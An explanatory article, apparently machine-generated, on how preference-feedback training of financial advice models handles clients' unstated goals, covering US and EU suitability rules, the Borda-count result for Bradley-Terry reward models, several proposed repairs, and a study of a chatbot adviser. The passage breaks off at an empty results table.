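# Hidden client goals in training financial advice models with preference feedback

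## Why can an advisory model not see what a client wants?

An advisory model is a language model that recommends what a particular person should do, here with their money. The quality of its advice depends on the client goal, which covers what the person wants the money for, by what date, which purpose comes first if there are several, and how much loss they could accept. Developers train such models partly on preference feedback, meaning people's judgements of which of two answers is better. The training data mostly records those judgements without the goals behind them, and clients often don't state their goals when they use the model.

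A client has $60,000 and asks where to put it. She wants the money for a deposit on a house in two years (probability 0.6) or for retirement in thirty (probability 0.4), and the adviser doesn't know which. The adviser can recommend cash (such as a savings account), a balanced fund (a mix of shares and bonds), or shares alone. The table shows how well each recommendation serves each goal, on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column is the average of the two scores, weighted by the probability of each goal.

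| Recommendation | House in two years (0.6) | Retirement in thirty years (0.4) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Balanced fund | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Shares | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The scores are made up and exaggerate the differences, but they rank the options as ordinary financial advice would. Shares can fall a long way in a bad year and may not recover before she has to pay the deposit. Cash is safe over two years but gives up most of the growth over thirty. An adviser who knows the goal can score 10 in either case. An adviser who doesn't know it does best by recommending the balanced fund, which has an expected score of 7 but is not the best choice for either goal.

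### Facts and goals

A client can provide documents showing her age, income, balances, debts and existing investments, or a program can fetch these facts. No document lists what the money is for, when she will need it, her priorities or how much loss she would accept. The acceptable loss depends partly on the facts and partly on her preferences. Risk capacity is how much loss her finances and time horizon can bear, regardless of her willingness, and an adviser can work out much of it from the facts after learning when she will need the money. Stated risk tolerance is how much risk she says she is willing to take, and only she can supply it.

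In the Rational Reminder podcast episode *The Shape of Financial Planning*, Michael Kothakota, a financial planner who lectures at Columbia University, describes his mathematical model of financial planning, which has a similar division. One part holds the structure: tax law, investment theory, actuarial calculations, and the way a decision in one area changes the others. A second part holds weights for what the client cares about, and a third tracks how urgent each area currently is. He keeps the structure and weights separate because the best plan changes with the weights, even when the structure is the same. Some of his divorced clients put no weight on leaving an estate because each assumes the former spouse will provide for the children. Other clients cut their spending when prices rise to protect an estate so large they could hardly spend it. He also mentions two brothers with similar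 jobs, equal inheritances and the same number of children who wanted quite different lives. These anecdotes don't show how common such cases are, but they do show that complete financial records may not be enough to determine the right advice.

Facts about a client can still change which goal is more likely. Given the payoffs in the table, the balanced fund is the best guess when the probability that the client is saving for a house is between 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose a model is given the facts that the client is 31, rents her flat and has a steady salary, and these raise the probability to 0.8. Cash then has an expected score of 8 and becomes the recommendation. But one in five such clients is saving for retirement, and for her the better-informed advice scores 0, while the balanced fund would have scored 7.

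### What a human adviser has to find out

Financial regulators have long required an adviser's recommendations to fit the client's objectives and risk tolerance as well as their circumstances, a requirement called suitability. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokers. Its rule *2111. Suitability* requires a broker to use reasonable diligence to learn the customer's investment profile, which includes age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, investment objectives, investment experience, time horizon, liquidity needs and risk tolerance. Of these, objectives, time horizon, liquidity needs and risk tolerance are goals, or close to it. The broker may recommend something only with enough information to reasonably believe that it suits that customer.

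A different American rule, Regulation Best Interest, covers the client with $60,000. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued it in 2019 for brokers who advise people on their personal or household money, and FINRA's rule exempts recommendations that fall under it. *Regulation best interest*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), lists the same nine items and requires a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation is in the best interest of the particular customer. A later SEC staff bulletin, quoted in InvestmentNews' *SEC drops final Reg BI staff bulletin, covering duty of care*, adds "financial goals" to the list.

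The text of Regulation Best Interest contains no instructions for when a customer leaves out information. FINRA's guidance on its own, separate rule does, and it is the clearest American statement of how a regulator thinks about the problem. FINRA writes that a broker "cannot make assumptions" about anything the customer declines to disclose, but may still make a recommendation if the remaining information is enough to judge suitability. Asking the customer ordinarily counts as reasonable diligence, and the broker may rely on the answer unless there are warning signs that it is wrong or that the customer is unclear about it. If a customer selects several objectives that appear inconsistent, the firm should clarify what she intends.

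European law is stricter about missing information. Under MiFID II, the European Union's directive on investment services, a firm must collect all "necessary information" about the client's knowledge, finances and objectives before it advises. Without that information, it "shall not recommend" anything, according to the official answer that Better Regulation reproduces. Britain has kept that wording in its own version of the article, *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gives the details in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023). Its examples of relevant information include the need to fund a future commitment such as a property purchase, which is the information the adviser in the example lacks.

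ESMA also says that a firm should ask a client what loss she would accept over a given period, rather than whether she feels comfortable with risk. The firm should compare her answers and contact her about material contradictions, such as a cautious risk profile alongside ambitious investment objectives. For automated advice, ESMA says that an online questionnaire should generally not let clients skip questions, and that the firm should address inconsistent answers, for instance by alerting the client or flagging the answers for follow-up.

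If the client refuses to give a date, a European firm that needs it to judge suitability cannot make a recommendation. An American broker who follows FINRA's guidance cannot assume "thirty years" and would have to argue that the rest of the profile is sufficient, which is hard when the date makes the difference between the best and the worst score in the table. Under either regime, recommending the balanced fund as a hedge between two goals looks difficult to defend when one question would have distinguished them.

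However, advisers who collect a client's profile don't necessarily use it. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) cites a study of Canadian households in which advisers' own characteristics, such as how they liked to invest, explained more of the variation in clients' portfolios than the clients' risk tolerance, age or investment horizon did. The forms also depend on clients' answers being more reliable than they are. So the rules set a standard for what an adviser ought to know, but they are weak evidence of what human advice achieves.

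### Chatbots with access to the accounts

These rules bind brokers, investment firms and banks. They don't require a general chatbot to ask anything unless its provider is one of those firms, and many people now take their money questions to general chatbots. *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, by Kemp for the polling company Gallup (August 2026), reported that three-quarters of Americans had sought financial guidance in the past year and that one in five of those had used AI. (Some press reports overstated AI use by giving the one-in-five figure as a share of all adults.) The survey covered 5,075 US adults aged 21 and over, according to the Associated Press story in The Korea Times, *Some use AI for financial guidance but few trust it* (2026). Only 3 percent of adults trusted AI "a great deal" for managing money.

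Among those who had looked for guidance, about a quarter of Gen Z and millennial adults went to AI, against 7 percent of baby boomers. Fewer in both younger groups went to a professional adviser (14 percent of Gen Z and 21 percent of millennials). Younger adults are also the most likely to have to divide their savings between a house deposit and a pension. Bobbi Rebell, a certified financial planner quoted in the story, objected that AI is "not asking you all the questions". She has a business interest in saying so, but her complaint is specific enough to check.

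In May 2026, OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that American users on its Pro plan could link their financial accounts to the chatbot. The cheaper Plus plan followed in June. OpenAI said that more than 200 million people a month bring money questions to ChatGPT. Once a user links the accounts, the model can read balances, transactions, investments and liabilities. But the user has to state their goals, as in "I'm saving up to buy a car early next year", which ChatGPT can then store as a "financial memory" for later conversations. Account linking therefore automates the factual half of an investment profile, while the other half, the user's goals, depends on what the user happens to mention. For example, a balance of $60,000 doesn't by itself show whether the user is saving for a house deposit or for retirement.

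The announcement shows two answers to a user who wants a plan to save a little more over the next few months, one with linked accounts and one without. Without the accounts, the model gives a generic list that starts by telling the user to pick a specific target and suggests some examples. With them, it proposes saving an extra $500 to $750 a month, capping dining at $450 and shopping at $300, and setting up an automatic transfer of $500. The model doesn't ask in either answer what the savings are for. That may do little harm here, since spending less on restaurants helps with most goals, but it would matter when the user next asks where the $500 should go.

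OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that a helpful response has to account for goals and timing and be clear about when more information is needed. The company worked with over 50 finance professionals to grade the system on an internal benchmark, where the default model at launch scored 79 out of 100. That score combines the experts' grades for quality with a measure of accuracy. It does not measure how often the model asked about a missing goal rather than guessing it.

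### Unsaid, unrecorded and unsettled goals

"The model doesn't know the goal" covers several situations, and they call for different remedies.

A client may know her goal, such as buying a house, but not mention it to the model. The model would learn it by asking a clarifying question, which is one it asks before advising because the answer could change the advice. Human advisers at the advisory firm Mission Wealth ask indirectly when a client has already consulted a chatbot. The firm's president, Dannell Stuart, says in InvestmentNews' *AI told this client when to retire. Mission Wealth's advisors disagreed* (2026) that they ask which prompts the client used, because the prompts help show what the client cares about most.

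Training data can also leave out the goals behind raters' choices. Suppose a rater compared two answers about investing a lump sum and preferred one, perhaps with her own house purchase or an imagined client in mind. The dataset recorded the question, the two answers and her choice, but not her reason. That reason is hidden context, which means anything that affects a rater's judgement but does not appear in the data. The model can't recover it by asking today's client questions. A developer would have to go back to the raters, or collect new comparisons with the goals written down.

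A client may also be undecided about her goal. Perhaps she would like a house if prices come down, and otherwise supposes the money is for old age. She will probably answer if an adviser asks, but she may make up the answer on the spot. Even a firm goal can change over the years. Kothakota told Rational Reminder that he was once among the planners who expected never to stop working, but that retirement has begun to look better as he gets older. If a client has decided but not said so, the 0.6 in the table reflects the adviser's uncertainty about an existing goal, whereas if she hasn't decided, it is at best a forecast of what she will choose. The balanced fund also looks better for an undecided client, since it serves her tolerably whichever goal she chooses.

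All of these causes can affect the same conversation. For example, a client may be undecided about her goals and not say so, and the model's training data may never have included clients' goals.

### How preference feedback trains a model

The client's unrecorded goal causes harm during training. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers. They give it a prompt, have it produce two answers, and ask a rater which is better. They repeat this many thousands of times, keeping the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice from each comparison.

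They then fit a reward model to these records. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r, as the answer's score. To connect scores with choices, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the two answers have equal scores, the formula gives a 50 percent chance that a rater picks A. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is about 73 percent, and if it is higher by 2, about 88 percent. The formula can also be used to estimate the gap in scores from raters' choices. The gap r_A − r_B equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A, so if raters choose A in 75 of 100 comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1 and the best-fitting gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. Adding 5 to every score would not change the predictions,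 because they depend only on the gaps between scores.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the formula. Training does this by minimising the sum of −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer) over all the pairs. A pair adds little to the sum when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one, and a lot when the rejected answer scores higher.

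The last stage changes the model that writes the answers, which the field calls the policy. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the quantity they maximise is

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy back, and the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Without the penalty, the policy tends to find odd answers that the reward model overrates. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy straight from the pairs, but it rests on the same Bradley-Terry formula.

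The formula assumes that each answer to a given prompt has one score, and that a rater who picks the lower-scoring answer does so by chance. It therefore treats disagreement between raters who want different things as random noise. A goal can affect the score only if it is written in the prompt. The client with $60,000 would have typed the same sentence whether she was saving for a house or for retirement, so the reward model has to give the answer "shares" a single score where the table has two, 0 and 10.

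## What does a model learn from preferences when the goals behind them are hidden?

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model's single score for each answer measures when raters judge by different goals. They write the utility of an answer as u(a, z), where a is the answer and z is the hidden context. The hidden context can be who the rater is, which instructions she followed or, for financial advice, the goal she judged by. The dataset records a but not z, and the developer fits a single score û(a) to all the comparisons.

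In this model, the rater always picks the answer with the higher utility for her own goal and chooses at random if there is a tie. The data contain only p(a, b), the share of comparisons in which a beats b across all the goals in the population.

Suppose 60 percent of raters judge the answers as if the client with $60,000 wants to buy a house in two years, and 40 percent as if the client wants to retire in thirty. The house raters rank cash first, then the balanced fund, then shares. The retirement raters rank them in the opposite order, so raters split 60 to 40 on every pair of answers.

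| Recommendation | Beats cash | Beats balanced fund | Beats shares | Average | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Balanced fund | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Shares | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 | 4 |

The fifth column shows each answer's average chance of beating another answer, called the Borda count after a voting rule. (The paper's formula also compares each answer with itself, counted as one half, which doesn't change the order.) Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count. Training therefore favours cash over the balanced fund, even though cash has an expected score of 6 and the fund has 7. Advice that took account of the goal would score 10.

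The fitted scores for these data are about 0.27 for cash, 0 for the balanced fund and −0.27 for shares. Policy training magnifies these gaps. The policy that best trades reward against distance from the starting model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β). If the three answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the trained model recommends cash about 93 percent of the time, even though the raters were split 60/40.

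### Why total wins decide the ranking

Fitting adjusts the scores until no small change improves the predictions. At that point, each answer satisfies

sum over b of σ(û(a) − û(b)) = sum over b of p(a, b)

where σ is the Bradley-Terry formula and b runs over the other answers. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number it actually had. For cash the right side is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The fitted model predicts that cash beats the balanced fund 57 percent of the time and shares 63 percent, so it gets both pairs slightly wrong and the total right.

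If one answer had more total wins than another but an equal or lower score, the formula would predict that it does no better than the other against any third answer and wins at most half of the direct comparisons between the two. Its predicted total would then be no higher than the other's, which contradicts the equation. So the scores must rank the answers in the same order as their total wins.

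The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, every pair compared equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. Real datasets don't meet these conditions exactly, since developers mostly compare answers that their current model tends to produce. But a larger dataset would not remove the problem. As *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes, the Bradley-Terry fit converges to the Borda ranking even with infinitely many samples. (That paper looks for the missing information in how long raters take to choose.)

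### How much a preference matters

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not by how much. A house saver gains 3 points by moving from the balanced fund to cash, and a retirement saver loses 7 by the same move, yet each preference counts as one vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count replaces a rater's utility for an answer with its percentile among her own utilities. The balanced fund is worth 7 out of 10 for both goals, but it counts as halfway because it ranks second of the three answers.

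Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the well-off majority, but a low-income student may miss the information that would have made college affordable.

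The fit ranks answers by expected utility if the hidden context acts like ordinary noise, shifting the utility of each answer independently and by amounts from the same distribution. The paper also requires a mild condition on the shape of that distribution. Financial goals don't act like this, because changing the goal from a house to retirement moves the utilities of cash and shares by 10 points in opposite directions and leaves the balanced fund's utility unchanged.

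A better algorithm can't fix this using the same data. Suppose the balanced fund scored 3 for both goals instead of 7. Every rater would make the same choices, but cash would now be the better recommendation for a client whose goal is unknown. The paper proves that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by expected utility. If raters gave numerical scores instead, an ordinary least-squares fit would recover the average, which is 7 for the balanced fund. However, this requires different raters' numbers to mean the same thing, and it gives the most influence to people with the most extreme scores, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

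Borda count also depends on which other answers are in the comparisons. If we add a second balanced fund that is identical to the first except for a higher fee, all raters like it slightly less. Cash still beats every other answer 60 to 40, so its Borda count stays at 0.6. The original balanced fund beats the new one every time, which raises its Borda count to (0.4 + 1 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.67. Training would therefore switch to recommending the original balanced fund because we added an answer that no rater ranks first. In this example, the switch happens to improve the advice.

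The rule also rewards tactical voting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the retirement raters pretended to prefer the balanced fund to shares, the fund's Borda count in the original three-way case would rise to 0.7. The model would then recommend the fund, which is worth 7 to these raters, instead of cash, which is worth 0.

Recent work tries to train a single policy on a better average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that one policy serving several types of user does best by maximising the average reward across the types, which here would favour the balanced fund. The developer needs information about the raters to find that average. With one of the paper's training objectives, the developer collects feedback from every type on the same pair of answers and trains only on pairs where all types agree. Under Bradley-Terry noise, the odds that all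 types pick A rather than all picking B equal the product of their separate odds, so the logarithm of those odds is the sum of the types' reward gaps. The method therefore relies on raters sometimes picking the answer they like less, because house and retirement raters who never made mistakes would never agree on a pair, and the model would learn nothing from them.

*The Sign Estimator*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, addresses the same problem. It finds that the standard fit gives too much influence to weak preferences and too little to strong ones, and proposes another way of combining the feedback. But even a perfect average would score only 7 with this client, because it would still give one recommendation to people who need different ones.

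### Why pairs cannot reveal the goals

A developer cannot always work out which groups of raters are behind a pattern of disagreement in pairwise choices, as three made-up populations of raters show.

| Population of raters | Every pair | Best of three: cash, balanced fund, shares |
|---|---|---|
| Half rank cash > balanced > shares, half the reverse | 50/50 | 50%, 0%, 50% |
| All six possible orders are equally common | 50/50 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
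| Nobody has a preference, and everyone picks at random | 50/50 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

The adviser needs to act differently for each of these populations. It matters a great deal which half the client belongs to in the first population, while any recommendation will do in the last. Yet a dataset of pairwise comparisons looks the same for all three. Asking raters to pick the best of three options separates the first population from the others, because nobody in it picks the balanced fund.

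In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) assume that each rater scores an answer by adding up its features, such as safety and growth, using her own weights, and then chooses between two answers with Bradley-Terry noise. If half the raters have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, every pair splits 50/50, whatever the weights are. The paper therefore proves that one pairwise choice per rater doesn't determine the distribution of weights, even with infinitely many raters.

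It is enough for each rater to choose once from three or more answers, according to a theorem the paper takes from econometrics, where researchers use similar models to study which cars people buy. The theorem requires that extreme weights be rare enough, that the answers vary along all the relevant features, and that the questions and answers shown to a rater not depend on her preferences. The last condition is plausible for hired raters who receive questions at random. It would often fail in a chatbot's own logs, since people saving for a house tend to ask about savings accounts and people planning for retirement tend to ask about pensions.

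Many varied pairs from the same rater would also reveal her weights. But the number of pairs needed grows with the number of features in the reward model, and a realistic language model has a very large number of features.

The final version of Chidambaram and colleagues' paper, published in 2026, is subtitled "The Necessity of Ternary Preferences". Its training method, EM-DPO, adapts direct preference optimisation to raters of unknown types. The developer chooses how many types to use and makes one copy of the model for each. The algorithm first estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each type, based on how well each copy predicts the rater's choices. It then trains each copy on everyone's choices, weighted by how likely each rater is to belong to that copy's type, and repeats the two steps.

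The researchers compared three-way choices with pairs, using simulated raters who each made a single choice. The raters had three personalities, two of them exact opposites. For the two opposites, models trained on three-way choices predicted preferences correctly 58.4 percent of the time. Models trained on pairs scored 51.5 and 55.0 percent, not far from guessing, and models trained on plentiful data with the true personality labels reached 76.0 and 77.3 percent. For the third personality, pairs did slightly better than three-way choices (65.1 against 63.4 percent). Asking for the best of three therefore helped with the opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to labelled data remained.

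For a user of unknown type, the same paper combines the copies into one policy with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most that any type loses compared with its own best policy. In the payoff table, this rule selects the balanced fund, which leaves either saver 3 points below their best option, while cash or shares would leave one of them 10 points below. In the personality test, the combined policy had a worst-case regret of 3.44, compared with 4.14 for a single model trained on everyone. This is a sensible hedge, but the theorem and the algorithm both concern how common each type is among raters, and a client who has typed one sentence hasn't yet revealed her type.

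Disagreement between raters may also not reflect goals at all. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider three explanations for a split vote: each rater is inconsistent, the raters have lasting differences, or some have no preference but the form required them to pick. Anonymous preference pairs show the average direction of preference but can't distinguish between these explanations.

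Two changes to data collection would separate the causes of disagreement between raters. The first is to ask the same rater the same question twice. If 60 percent of raters always choose cash and 40 percent always choose shares, two different raters disagree 48 percent of the time, while a single rater always repeats her answer. If every rater instead chooses cash with a 60 percent chance each time, both rates of disagreement are 48 percent. The difference between the two rates measures lasting disagreement. The second change is to let raters decline to choose, which shows how many have no preference. In simulations built to match the theory, a rule that used only pairwise choices was close to chance at deciding whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise the answer or ask for more information. With repeated questions and the option to decline, the rule identified all three cases.

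Asking a rater the same question twice shows whether her preference is stable, but not what goal is behind it. A rater who consistently prefers shares may be saving for retirement or may simply like taking risks.

### Predicting a spread instead of a score

The repair that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, distributional preference learning, keeps the comparisons but changes what the reward model produces. In one version the model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It predicts that

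P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The other version gives each answer a probability for each of several fixed utility levels. In both, a wide spread is meant to show that an answer's value depends on something missing from the data.

The researchers tried this on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers. Raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the researchers fitted the model without indicating which criterion applied. They measured the effect with r², the share of the variation in utility that the answers themselves explain. In the mean-and-deviation version, r² was 0.89 for the helpful half alone and 0.77 for the harmless half, but only 0.53 for the combined data, so the method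 did detect that information was missing.

They then scored each answer by the bottom 1 percent of its distribution rather than its average, to penalise answers whose value was in dispute. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25.1 percent of the time. The cautious version with fixed utility levels did so 13.4 percent of the time, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent.

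In the financial example, accurate spreads would be equally wide for cash and shares and zero for the balanced fund. But the formula treats the values of two answers as independent, whereas a change of goal raises the value of cash and lowers that of shares, or the reverse. Suppose cash beats the balanced fund 60 percent of the time, and the balanced fund beats shares 60 percent of the time. Even with accurate spreads, the formula would predict that cash beats shares 64 percent of the time, when the correct figure is 60.

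The mean-and-deviation version can fit all three splits almost perfectly in two other ways. If it gives cash a wide spread and the other two answers almost none, the cautious rule avoids cash and recommends the balanced fund, with an expected score of 7. If it gives the wide spread to shares instead, the rule recommends cash, with an expected score of 6. Both results assume that the two small spreads are equal. The comparisons give no reason to prefer one fit over the other. The data would also be the same if all raters shared one goal and chose inconsistently. When every pair splits 50/50, all the means are equal and any set of spreads fits equally well.

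At best, the model learns that people vary a lot in how much they value cash. It has no input it can use to infer whether a particular client is one of the 60 percent who want cash.

### Keeping several reward functions

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that a model with a separate distribution for each answer loses track of which raters hold which preferences. It can represent that some raters value cash and some value shares, but not whether they are the same raters. This may not matter for a single recommendation, but it does for a series, because a plan that always suits the same half of clients would look the same as one that suits each half in turn.

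The paper's alternative is to keep a set of complete reward functions or policies, in the hope that the set contains a good one for each hidden group. The method treats each recorded preference as a separate test that a candidate can pass or fail. A candidate is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate passes all the same tests and at least one more. The paper proves that, without noise, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal.

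The search starts from random candidates. It shuffles the preferences, keeps the candidates that satisfy the first one, then those that also satisfy the second, and so on until one candidate is left. It skips any preference that no remaining candidate satisfies, and if several candidates remain at the end, it picks one. Repeating this with new shuffles produces a varied group of survivors. The search then changes the survivors slightly at random and repeats the process with them.

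The theorem guarantees that each group's best policy is Pareto-optimal, but some Pareto-optimal policies may belong to no group. In the financial example, one shuffle might begin with a house rater's choice of cash over shares, followed by a retirement rater's choice of shares over the balanced fund. The only ranking that passes both puts cash first, then shares, then the balanced fund, and no rater holds that ranking. All six possible rankings are Pareto-optimal, since each passes half of the six different preferences in the data. Such mixtures of different raters' preferences may be harder to produce when there are many prompts and the model has to generalise between them, but the theorem doesn't exclude them.

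Even a perfect set of policies would include one for clients saving for a house and another for clients saving for retirement, so the adviser would still have to choose between them. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues suggest choosing based on a few examples of the client's own preferences, which the client would have to provide.

### Inferring a user from earlier choices

Variational preference learning builds that step into the reward model. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) group the training comparisons by rater. They only need to know which rater made each choice.

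One part of the system, the encoder, takes several of a rater's choices and produces a probability distribution over z, a list of numbers that summarises her preferences. A second part takes a new answer and z and predicts how she would score the answer. Training adjusts both parts so the predicted scores match her other choices, and a penalty keeps the distribution of z close to a standard bell curve. The developer can then train a policy that also takes z as an input. When a new user compares a few pairs of answers, the encoder estimates her z from those choices and the policy adapts to it.

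This is the first of the repairs that can produce different advice for two clients who type the same question. The researchers tested it on language using a public dataset with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They created two simulated users, each caring about only one quality, and removed the pairs on which both users agreed. A reward model built on GPT-2, a small older language model, predicted the users' choices correctly 75 percent of the time, against 50 percent for both the standard fit and distributional preference learning. With four simulated users, its accuracy was 61 percent, against 53 percent for the two older methods. Removing the agreements meant the older methods were bound to do poorly, but the gain still shows that a few choices can carry information about the user.

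The researchers compare using the procedure in a deployed chatbot to a survey in which each user answers 2 to 8 questions from a known set. They also let the system choose the pairs expected to reveal most about z. In simulated robot tasks, the system then needed half as many comparisons to reach the same performance.

Later work found that the method can fail without an obvious sign. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained it on similar simulated users and found that z sometimes stopped carrying any information about them. The scoring part had learned to predict choices from the text alone, so the system again used one reward for everyone. Even on a toy dataset about favourite pets, this happened with an 8-billion-parameter model but not with a 3-billion-parameter one.

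To test for this failure, they reverse all of a rater's choices to create an imaginary opposite rater, then run both sets of choices through the encoder. If the two results are the same, z contains nothing about the rater's preferences. To fix the failure, they train the encoder to give opposite raters mirror-image values of z, let z follow a more flexible distribution than a bell curve, and give z more weight when the user's choices provide a clear signal. They report less collapse and better predictions, though again with simulated types of users.

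Another successor, *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), adapts the approach to federated learning, which keeps people's raw data on their own devices. That would be attractive for financial conversations, but the system still has to infer z from each user's choices.

Using z for financial goals raises problems that these tests don't cover. The method assumes that a rater's hidden context stays the same across her comparisons. But a hired rater may imagine a young house buyer for one question and a retired couple for the next, and a real client may have one pot of money for a house and another for old age, so her goal depends on which money she is asking about. Another problem is that the encoder will learn whatever best explains the choices in its training data, which could easily be a taste for short answers.

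The comparisons also rely on clients knowing which investments suit their goals, though clients who know this have less need of advice. In the example, a single choice between cash and shares would reveal the goal of a client who knows which one suits it. But a house saver who believes that shares always do well over two years would choose shares, and the encoder would mistake her for a retirement saver.

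### Writing the goal into the prompt

The alternative is to record the goal in words and give it to the reward model with the question. "Where should I put $60,000 for a house deposit in two years?" and "Where should I put $60,000 for retirement in thirty years?" are different prompts, so the standard formula can give "shares" a low score for the first and a high score for the second. Raters who judge by the written goal no longer disagree because they have different goals in mind. In the example, cash wins every comparison for the house and shares win every comparison for retirement. Borda count does no damage when all the voters rank the options in the same order, so each client gets advice worth 10.

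*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) falls between the two approaches. It derives a written persona for the reward model's prompt instead of a list of numbers. A client could read a sentence such as "prefers safe investments" and correct it, which she can't do with z. But a persona describes what a client is like, which may not reveal her goal. A cautious client may still be saving for a retirement thirty years away.

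When training examples include a written goal, raters have to judge by that goal rather than their own, and the examples have to cover enough purposes and dates for the model to handle new ones. Developers can't repair existing datasets by guessing the goals afterwards, because preference pairs can't reveal them. If a developer mixes the new examples with old ones that have no goal attached, the model will still learn the Borda answer for questions that don't state a goal. As before, it would tell a client who writes only "Where should I put $60,000?" to hold cash.

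## Do clients' ratings show whether advice served their goals?

Writing the goal into the prompt helps only if raters can tell which answer serves it. Suppose the client with $60,000 has said she wants a house in two years, and she gives the model's answer a thumbs up. She knows her goal better than anyone, but she may not know how far shares can fall in that time, which is the kind of thing people ask an adviser about.

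Economists call something a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after buying it. Many car repairs are credence goods, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed all the new parts. Financial advice is similar. If a client puts her deposit into shares and they happen to rise, she will be pleased with advice that risked a loss she couldn't afford.

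### What clients notice about human advisers

*Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice* (Reuter and Schoar, 2024) reviews the research on human advisers. Most advice concerns long-term problems such as retirement, so households and researchers learn slowly whether it was good. If clients can't tell good advice from bad, better advisers may earn no more than worse ones. The clients who understand least about finance stand to gain the most from advice but are also the least likely to recognise bad advice.

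Several studies in the review show that clients follow advice for reasons other than how well it serves them. At a Swiss bank, clients kept following advisers' suggestions even though those trades did worse than the ones clients made on their own. At a German savings bank that assigned clients to advisers at random, male clients more often accepted recommendations from male advisers and from advisers near their own age. In an Australian experiment, clients were more likely to follow an adviser's self-interested advice if the adviser had earned their trust at the first meeting with good advice on an easy topic. Chatbots could gain trust in the same way. A user who checks a model's explanation of how a savings account works and finds it correct may then trust the model on a question she can't check.

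These studies mostly measure whether clients follow advice, not how they rate it. Reuter and Schoar also note that there is little research on how clients revise their opinion of an adviser over time.

### A test with a chatbot adviser

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues compared people's ratings of a chatbot adviser with the quality of the decisions they made after talking to it. They recruited 64 people from universities in Britain and Japan (their conference slides give the number as 60). The adviser was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Each participant played an investor described in a written profile. One investor wanted growth, one wanted steady income, and one was happy to take large risks. Financial experts helped write the profiles, listed each investor's preferences, and ranked stocks by how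 well they suited that investor.

The first stage tested elicitation, which means finding out a person's goals or preferences by asking them or having them choose. The model interviewed the participant and wrote a summary of the investor's preferences, such as favoured industries and whether dividends mattered. The researchers measured how closely the summary matched the experts' list. Human experts who did the same interviews scored 0.85 on average, and the model scored 0.70. Most of the gap came from the risk-taking profile, where the human experts scored 0.89 and the model 0.53. On the other two profiles, the model did about as well as the experts.

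Some of the errors came from the participants. One asked for companies with high growth potential but then chose "value" stocks, shares that look cheap relative to the company's earnings. Another wanted companies that hold steady through recessions but picked an industry that does badly in them. The model also made mistakes. One participant mentioned liking "stable companies" and later said he was young and wanted aggressive growth, but the model recommended cautious dividend stocks. When a participant wavered between growth and value, the model sometimes settled on growth without checking.

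In the second stage, participants discussed four stocks with the model, one at a time, and ranked them by how likely they were to buy each one. They did this with two versions of the model. Some participants compared a version that used the interview summary with one that didn't. Others compared an extroverted persona with a conscientious one, both of which used the summary. The researchers measured how closely each ranking matched the experts' with a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and 0 on average for random guesses.

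| Version of the adviser | Average correlation with the experts' ranking |
|---|---|
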